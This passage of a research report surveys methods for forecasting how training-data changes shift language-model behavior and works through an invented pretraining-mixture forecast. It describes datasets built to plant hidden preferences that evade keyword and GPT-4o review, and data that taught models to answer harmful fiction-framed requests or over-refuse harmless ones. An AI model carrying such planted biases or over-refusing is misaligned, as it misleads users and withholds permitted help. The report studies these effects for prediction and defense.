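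### Reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. Such models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench tests for this bias in three parts. The better answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy part, the worse answer is longer or more formatted in the Hard part, and the two match in style in the Normal part.

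They measured how 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each part, then solved for weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. They also tried a finer target that treated five subject categories separately, which gave 15 measurements. Each row of the table averages results from five seeds.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
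| Three-measurement target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Fifteen-measurement target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

With the simpler target, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the score on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the measurements contained information beyond length.

The simpler target also did serious damage that its three measurements could not show. One category contains harmless questions that sound alarming but that the model should answer. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, and restoring that weight reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3. With the finer target, accuracy on these questions fell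 by only 1.7 points, but the score on the separate benchmark fell by 4.3 points.

Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised the Hard scores of other models in its family, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. The gain was only 2.8 points on a model from another family. If the same held for pretraining, a developer could measure responses on a smaller model from the same family as the target.

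The measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, before any retraining. The reweighting was far stronger than the linear theory allows for, and for 5.3% of the pairs the calculated weight was negative, so the researchers swapped the better and worse answers. They used the derivatives to decide which way to change the data, but chose the target and the strength of the change by trying several options and checking the results.

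### Adding an average of the data to the model

A cheaper approach skips derivatives altogether. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, set the task of predicting unintended effects of fine-tuning data, which they call Data2Behavior. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the candidate examples through the existing model and average its internal activity at the last token of each, layer by layer.
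2. Ask the model test questions, adding this average, multiplied by a strength α, to its internal activity at each layer.
3. Count how often the answers show the behavior in question.

They tested it on datasets built to give a model hidden preferences, with every visible reference to the preferred thing removed. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, when asked for its favorite animal, place or leader:

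| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the changes for pandas and the UK well. It got the direction right for Reagan but did not predict that the answers would change almost completely, and it got the direction wrong for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, so that change was probably a side effect of fine-tuning.

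Even the good predictions benefited from hindsight, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose α in advance. A larger α would not have improved the Reagan forecast, because the model began to produce nonsense at a strength of about 3.

The method ranked two sets of everyday instructions as greater safety risks than two sets of computer code. But after fine-tuning, the models trained on code gave more unsafe answers (45.4% and 47.9%) than those trained on instructions (41.9% and 44.9%). The method's main attraction is its speed. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on one chip, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

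### Reading concepts in the data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predict the results of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, ideally one per concept. If the features for a concept are more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, training should make that concept more common in the model's own answers.

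The test used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs. Across groups of features, the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes measured after training (an R² of 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. The method needs a trained autoencoder and a pass over the data, but no trial training run.

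Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, stresses that the method can find behaviors nobody had thought to test for. Some pairs in Dolci rewarded answering harmful requests presented as fiction, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests. Other pairs rewarded flattering people who proposed nonsensical physics. The model's general flattery scores hardly changed, so standard tests would have missed this.

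Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also studies traits such as flattery. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Before fine-tuning a model on a dataset, developers can measure how far the dataset will push the model along that direction. According to the paper's summary, this measurement predicted well which of the researchers' datasets would produce which traits, and it could also flag individual examples. In principle, it takes little compute, because it requires reading the model's activity but not training the model.

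### Where a derivative fails

A derivative describes a small change, and a switch is by definition a large one. Suppose the fraction of answers that follow the specialized strategy depends on code's share s, in percentage points, as

1/(1 + e^(−(s − m)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at the midpoint m. The plan is again to raise code from 10% to 20%. The table compares a straight-line extrapolation from the slope at 10% with the curve itself.

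| Midpoint m | Specialized answers at 10% code | Linear prediction at 20% | Actual value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 99.3% |
| 18% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 88% |
| 21% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 27% |

All of the linear predictions show little change. In the bottom row, the midpoint lies just beyond the planned change, so the new model would still mostly use the general strategy. But the forecast would not show that two more points of code would raise specialized answers from 27% to 73%. A linear forecast from a measurement at the midpoint would instead overestimate the change, because the slope there is 25 percentage points of specialized answers per point of code, and the straight line soon passes 100%.

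Using φ to measure the log-odds of a specialized answer would help in this example. The log-odds are s − m, a straight line, so their derivative would give the right answer in all three rows. Developers should therefore work with the logarithms of the probabilities for each strategy's answer. This requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities and a true curve that is close to a sigmoid. It would fail under the capacity theory of the biography experiments, in which a fact's recall stays at zero until the share reaches a threshold, so there is no slope to measure below the threshold on any scale.

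The way researchers sample altered copies of a model creates another problem. In the four-copy example, the linear prediction for the test loss is 0.55 when all the data comes from the new source. Reweighting the copies gives 0.661, and no reweighting could go below 0.66, the loss of the best copy. If every copy near the current model uses the general strategy, their differences contain little information about a specialized solution elsewhere, so it mattered that Wang and Murfet had both general and specialized models.

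### Rising sensitivity as a warning

The slope of a sigmoid grows before the curve reaches its midpoint, which might give developers some notice. With a midpoint of 15% code, the share of specialized answers rises by about 0.09 percentage points per point of code when code makes up 8% of the data, 0.66 at 10% and 4.5 at 12%, so the slope grows about sevenfold with each two-point step. A developer who measured models trained at those three shares could see that a larger change was coming, even though specialized answers still made up less than 5% of answers at 12% code.

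Physics partly supports the idea. As a magnet is heated toward the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, its susceptibility grows without limit. But abrupt transitions, such as boiling, can happen without this kind of warning, and a jump between separate solutions may be more like boiling.

The closest evidence comes from Hitchcock and colleagues, who found that a susceptibility changed sign at about the time a network trained to simulate colliding grains learned to handle collisions. In Wang and Murfet's language models, the response to repeated pairs grew as the induction heads formed. Both signals accompanied a change instead of preceding it, and both appeared during training on fixed data, so neither result shows that sensitivity rises before a switch caused by a new mixture.

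A proper test could use runs in which a switch happened. Researchers would measure sensitivity at the checkpoints or shares leading up to the switch, and do the same in similar runs without one. They would need the second group to count false alarms, because sensitivity may also rise for reasons unrelated to strategy.

### Behaviors that nobody has named

Most of these methods require the developer to decide in advance what to measure. A susceptibility requires a quantity φ, Data2Behavior requires test questions, and a persona vector requires a trait. The damage to the reward model shows what can happen when a behavior is left out, since its simpler target contained no separate measurement for harmless questions that sound alarming.

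The autoencoder method needs no such list, but it can only detect concepts that the existing model already represents. This limitation is acceptable in preference training, which mostly strengthens or weakens what a model can already do, but it matters more in pretraining, where a new source may teach the model something new. The method also depends on people recognizing that a group of features is a sign of trouble. A developer could not tell from a group labeled "repeated sentence patterns" whether the model will follow reversed labels on film reviews.

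### What a pretraining mixture would require

For the plan to double code, which moves ten percentage points of share from web text to code, the susceptibility calculation takes a simple form. If q′ is the whole new mixture, then

ΔL = 0.1 × (loss on code − loss on web text)

and h = 1 is the complete plan. For φ, the developer could use the average log-odds of the prompt's label on the 400 reversed film reviews. The calculation then asks whether altered copies of the old model that predict code relatively well also tend to follow the prompt less.

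This should take much less compute than reweighting individual examples. Wang, Donoway and Murfet saved 400 altered copies of a model and ran each on all 74,508 pairs, which took about 30 million evaluations. Running 400 copies on 1,000 web documents and 1,000 code documents would take 800,000. The documents must represent the planned files, and the developer would still have to generate the copies.

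The other methods need more adapting. Pretraining text doesn't come in preferred and rejected pairs, so the autoencoder method would have to compare the text being added with the text being removed. Bhalla and colleagues used a version for unpaired fine-tuning data, and Goodfire plans to extend its tools to midtraining. Persona vectors usually describe a finished assistant, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model's internal representation of a trait changes when the model adopts another persona. Vectors from an assistant may therefore be unreliable for a pretrained model with no settled persona.

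Averages are particularly poor at distinguishing repetition from variety. Training twice on the same code files leaves their average representation unchanged, and adding new files of a similar kind would barely change it. Data2Behavior would therefore predict nearly the same behavior whether the plan repeats files or adds new ones, although repetition favors memorizing and variety favors learning a general method.

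Timing is a problem for all of these methods because they measure how a trained model would respond to new data, whereas the target run starts from random weights and uses the new mixture throughout. In Dong's experiments, repeated passages introduced late had to make up a much larger share of the data to have the same effect. Measuring several early checkpoints of the old run, as well as the finished model, would show whether the predicted effect depends on when the new data arrive.

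Developers could check the method on proxy runs before relying on it. They would measure small models trained on the old mixture, write down the predicted change in log-odds for several new mixtures, and train on those mixtures with several seeds. At least one of the new mixtures should be known to cause a switch, because a method can predict many small changes well and still miss a switch.

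## A forecast worked through from planned change to decision

Suppose a developer wants to raise the combined share of code and mathematics in the pretraining data from 15% to 35%, taking the whole increase from varied web text. The current model follows unusual labels given in a prompt, such as "Negative" for favorable film reviews, and the developer wants to forecast whether the new model will stop doing so. The case, including its costs and trial results, is invented, but the sizes of the text collections come from *Olmo 3*.

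An optimizer can produce a plan like this. *Olmix* lead author Mayee Chen said in a talk published by Snorkel AI that loosening the limit on repetition raised the share of software development data in the proposed mixture from under 10% to about 35%.

### Writing the forecast and counting the data

The target run will train a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. The new mixture raises code from 11% to 25% and mathematics from 4% to 10%, and lowers web text from 85% to 65%. The developer already has a model of the same size, trained on the old mixture for the same number of tokens.

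The developer reuses the 400 reversed-label prompts and the cutoffs of two thirds and one third from the earlier invented forecast, and averages scores over the last ten checkpoints. A second set of 400 prompts uses meaningless labels such as "dax" and "wug". These labels have no memorized meaning to contradict, so the second set may give useful results for models too small to follow reversed labels. Meaningless labels are still harder for small models, which lost more accuracy than large ones when Wei and colleagues replaced ordinary labels with unrelated words.

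The next step is to calculate the repetition counts:

| | Collection (tokens) | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 137 billion | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.5 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Web text | 8.14 trillion | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Chen, Murray and colleagues keep repetition below k passes by limiting each domain's share to k × (tokens in the collection) ÷ (tokens in the run). With k = 4, code can make up at most 27.4% of the run and mathematics at most 11.1%, so the planned shares are just within the limits. In a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's, the same shares would require almost 11 passes over both collections.

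The old run already used every code file, so the new mixture repeats those files more often but adds no new programming tasks. It also includes fewer tasks from the web. Suppose the web collection contains 400,000 unusual labeling schemes, each explained on a single page. The old run would include about 84,000 of them and the new run about 64,000.

More repetition and fewer tasks both favor a specialized strategy. But code is bursty, because a variable name may occur many times in one file with a meaning defined in that file, and burstiness favors in-context learning. Repetition and task counts alone are therefore not enough to predict even the direction of the effect.

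### Running the proxies and looking for a threshold

The developer trains proxy models of several sizes with the target run's repetition counts. Models with 150 million weights can't distinguish favorable reviews from hostile ones, so the developer drops that size. That leaves 20 runs of models with 400 million weights and 10 of models with 1 billion, with five seeds for each mixture. Together they use about 27% as much compute as the target run.

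The table gives the average log-odds of the prompt's label on the reversed reviews. Zero means the model gives both labels the same probability, and a negative number means it favors the usual meaning.

| Code and mathematics | 400 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | −1.0 | not run |
| 35% | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| 45% | −2.1 | not run |

The mixture breaks the repetition limit at 45%, but it is still worth testing. Chen, Murray and colleagues got a better final mixture when they applied the limit only to the final choice than when they also applied it to the proxy runs.

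For the smaller models, the log-odds fall by 0.01 per percentage point between 15% and 25%, by 0.03 between 25% and 35%, and by 0.08 above 35%. If there is a threshold at this size, it probably lies above 35%. The target model might reach it at a lower share, since larger models specialized more readily in the regression experiments. A mixture with 25% code and mathematics looks safer.

### From proxy results to a probability

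Between the 15% and 35% mixtures, the gap in log-odds is 0.4 for the smaller models and 0.8 for the larger ones. The target model is seven times larger again, which is about 2.1 further steps of the same proportion. The existing 7-billion-weight model has log-odds of 2.0. The developer considers three ways in which the gap could grow:

| Growth of the gap | Gap at 7 billion | New model's log-odds | Weight | Chance of a switch | Product |
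|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adds 0.4 per step | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Doubles with each step | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.30. The 0.20 in the middle row comes from the seeds. At 1 billion weights, one of the five new-mixture models used the specialized strategy, and the average log-odds of those five models were close to those in that row. None of the five old-mixture models used the strategy. One in five is weak evidence because it is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 62%.

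The weights are a matter of judgment. Moving most of the weight from doubling to no growth lowers the total to about 0.2, while giving doubling a weight of 0.45 raises the total to about 0.45. The developer therefore states a probability of 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.45.

The range should also be wide because the proxies are small. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of how often a large model would solve a set of problems. On one benchmark, the forecasts were useful only if they included models with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. Here, each run with 1 billion weights uses about 1/50 of the target's compute, but each run with 400 million uses only about 1/300, and the estimated growth of the gap depends on both sizes.

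### Is another trial worth buying?

Let one unit be the cost of the target run. Suppose a switch would cost 10 units, because the developer would have to train again, repeat the post-training and release the model late. The safer mixture makes the model worth 2 units less, because it is weaker at programming and mathematics, and we assume for simplicity that this mixture carries no risk of a switch.

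The planned mixture has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the safer mixture is better. The two would have the same expected loss at a probability of 0.2.

The developer could also spend 0.5 units on 24 more runs with 1 billion weights. Suppose this trial would detect 80% of switches and give a false alarm in 10% of cases without a switch. The developer would use the safer mixture after an alarm and the planned mixture otherwise.

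| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch detected | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Switch missed | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |
| False alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 |
| No switch, no alarm | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of the trial | | | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **1.72** |

The trial lowers the expected cost from 2 to 1.72, so it is worth buying at any price below 0.78. With these error rates and this price, the trial is the best option when the probability of a switch is between 0.11 and 0.38. Below that range, the developer should use the planned mixture without a trial. Above it, the developer should use the safer mixture.

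A less reliable trial might detect 60% of switches and give false alarms in 30% of the other cases. Its expected cost is

0.5 + (0.18 × 2) + (0.12 × 10) + (0.21 × 2) = 2.48

which is worse than choosing the safer mixture immediately. Even if this trial were free, it would save only 0.02. If it detected just half of the switches, it would be worthless. The probability of a switch after a reassuring result would still be 0.15/0.64, or 23%, so the developer would choose the safer mixture whatever the result.

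The developer also has to know how reliable a trial is. If similar trials detected 8 of 10 known switches, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The trial is worth 0.5 only if that rate is above 68%.

The penalty for a switch is also uncertain, because later training might restore the lost behavior. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tested fine-tuning on prompts with arbitrary symbols as labels. This fine-tuning restored the ability to follow reversed labels, which models had lost during instruction tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no reversed labels. If a similar repair cut the penalty for a switch from 10 to 6, the planned mixture would be slightly better than the safer one (1.8 compared with 2), but running the trial would still be best at 1.48. However, the repair may not work if pretraining never built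 the ability.

### Testing the model during the run

Suppose the developer runs the more reliable trial and it gives no alarm. The probability of a switch is now 0.06/0.69, or about 9%, and the developer starts the target run with the planned mixture.

Testing every 100 billion tokens gives 20 test points, which the developer can compare with checkpoints of the old run at the same token counts. Results from a single checkpoint can be misleading because the learning rate strongly affects a model's performance in the middle of a run. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the developers could copy the model at regular intervals, lower the copy's learning rate to zero, and test it. This took too much compute for the larger model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

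The test can also be unstable. The Olmo 3 team dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models kept alternating between the more and less common answers. Film reviews with two labels could have the same problem, which is another reason to balance the labels and record the log-odds as well as the answers.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a curve to the first part of a run to predict the final loss on mathematics. The same approach could fail badly at predicting a model's strategy, because a model can specialize late and with little warning. Tests should therefore be more frequent near the end of the run.

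### Passing fluctuations and lasting switches

A model can switch back and forth between strategies while the data mix stays the same, so one test below the cutoff is not enough to act on. Suppose the old run fell below the cutoff at 10% of its test points, and that these dips were independent. A run with 20 tests would then have about a 16% chance of containing two dips in a row but only a 1.6% chance of containing three, so three in a row is a reasonable alarm.

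If a lasting switch would cause such an alarm 70% of the time, an alarm raises the probability of a switch from 9% to about 81%. But real dips may last for several tests. If 5% of runs without a lasting switch would give a false alarm, the probability after an alarm is about 57%.

A short experiment can provide better evidence. The developer makes two copies of the current checkpoint and trains each for another 10 billion tokens, one on the new mixture and one on the old. Together, the two runs use 1% as much compute as the target run.

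- If both copies recover, the fall was probably a passing fluctuation, and the run can continue.
- If only the copy on the old mixture recovers, the new mixture is probably responsible, and changing the data from this point may be enough.
- If neither recovers, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the fall and continue from there on the safer mixture.

The developer should run several tests on each copy, because a single good score could be a fluctuation. Even with the right data, the developer may need to return to an earlier point in training, because the same data can have less effect when added late, as with the induction heads Dong studied.

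The developer loses little by returning to an earlier checkpoint if they act early. Suppose the alarm comes at 60% of the run and the last good checkpoint is at 45%. Repeating that stretch adds a loss of 0.15 units, and using the safer mixture may add as much as 2 more. Continuing with a 57% chance of a switch has an expected loss of 5.7 units.

The developer could also search for a better mixture from the current checkpoint. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) trains a model on equal shares of five domains for the first 20% of the run. It then trains five small add-on sets of weights, one mostly on each domain, and blends them in 20 proportions to imitate training on 20 mixtures. A formula fitted to the blends' losses sets the mixture for the remaining 80%. Running the reversed reviews on the same blends would take little extra compute, although nobody has shown that blending predicts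 a strategy as well as it predicts loss.

Changing the mixture partway through training makes the original forecast impossible to score, so the developer should write a new one for the rest of the run. Such changes will be common in projects that adapt as they go. For example, Marin, an open project that trains language models, started its 8-billion-parameter model without a settled recipe and planned to add new data along the way.

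### A run that went back

Marin's record of its 32-billion-weight model includes both temporary and lasting changes. The loss spiked frequently during the first 70,000 steps but recovered each time. At 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. The team kept that checkpoint's weights and changed how the model computes attention, and the training loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

A different problem appeared in the cooldown, which *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes as a final stage with a falling learning rate and higher-quality data. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted and never returned to its earlier level, while the loss on held-out text stayed stable. The team concluded that the shift came from the data, not from a change in the model. The proportions of the data mix were the same as before, but a weak shuffling method had probably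 grouped related documents together.

The model also scored surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Test questions had entered the training data in a different format from the evaluation's, which seems to have made the model worse at answering them in the evaluation format.

The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the shuffling method and much of the mathematics data, and repeated the cooldown. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. The abandoned cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the tokens used to train the final model. The team changed several things at once, so the scores don't measure how much each change helped.

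### Public forecasts and their outcomes

The most precise public forecasts are about loss. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a 2026 model card, reports a forecast registered in advance for a model with 25 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a later forecast of a 2.252 loss for a model with 129 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active for each token. The actual loss was lower.

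OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval that OpenAI registered before training finished. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the prediction for the third-easiest group, which was accurate.

In the same report, GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether models judge bets by the odds and not by how they turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, so simply extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. Marin's team was similarly surprised when training was unstable at 32 billion weights, because an 8-billion-weight run and a trial with 70 billion weights had both been stable.

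None of these forecasts was about the effect of changing the mixture. *Olmo 3* does describe a change in behavior caused by data, which the team discovered in a trial. They tested adding example conversations late in pretraining, with special markers for the start and end of each message. The resulting models kept producing the markers in their answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%. The team removed the markers from the final data.

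The same team ran a trial that resembles the plan to add code and mathematics. They trained for 100 billion tokens on a mixture with more mathematics, code and written reasoning, and no question-answering or instruction data. The average programming score was 35.6, compared with 31.2 for the final mixture, while the average for answering questions in free text was 65.9, compared with 73.1. The missing question-answering data may explain much of the lower free-text score, and the team did not measure which strategies the model used.

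The closest published example of forecasting a strategy is a research paper, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies which rules a model keeps during pretraining. Its predictions and pass marks went into a dated public record before the relevant data existed or had been read. An early pilot had one prediction, which considered only the training budget, and it failed. All four predictions for a later grid of runs passed. Predictions whose tests turned out to be invalid counted as neither passes nor failures. The study also set aside unevaluated models from three seeds for a later replication. A developer could likewise publish the 0.3, the prompts and the cutoffs before the target run starts.
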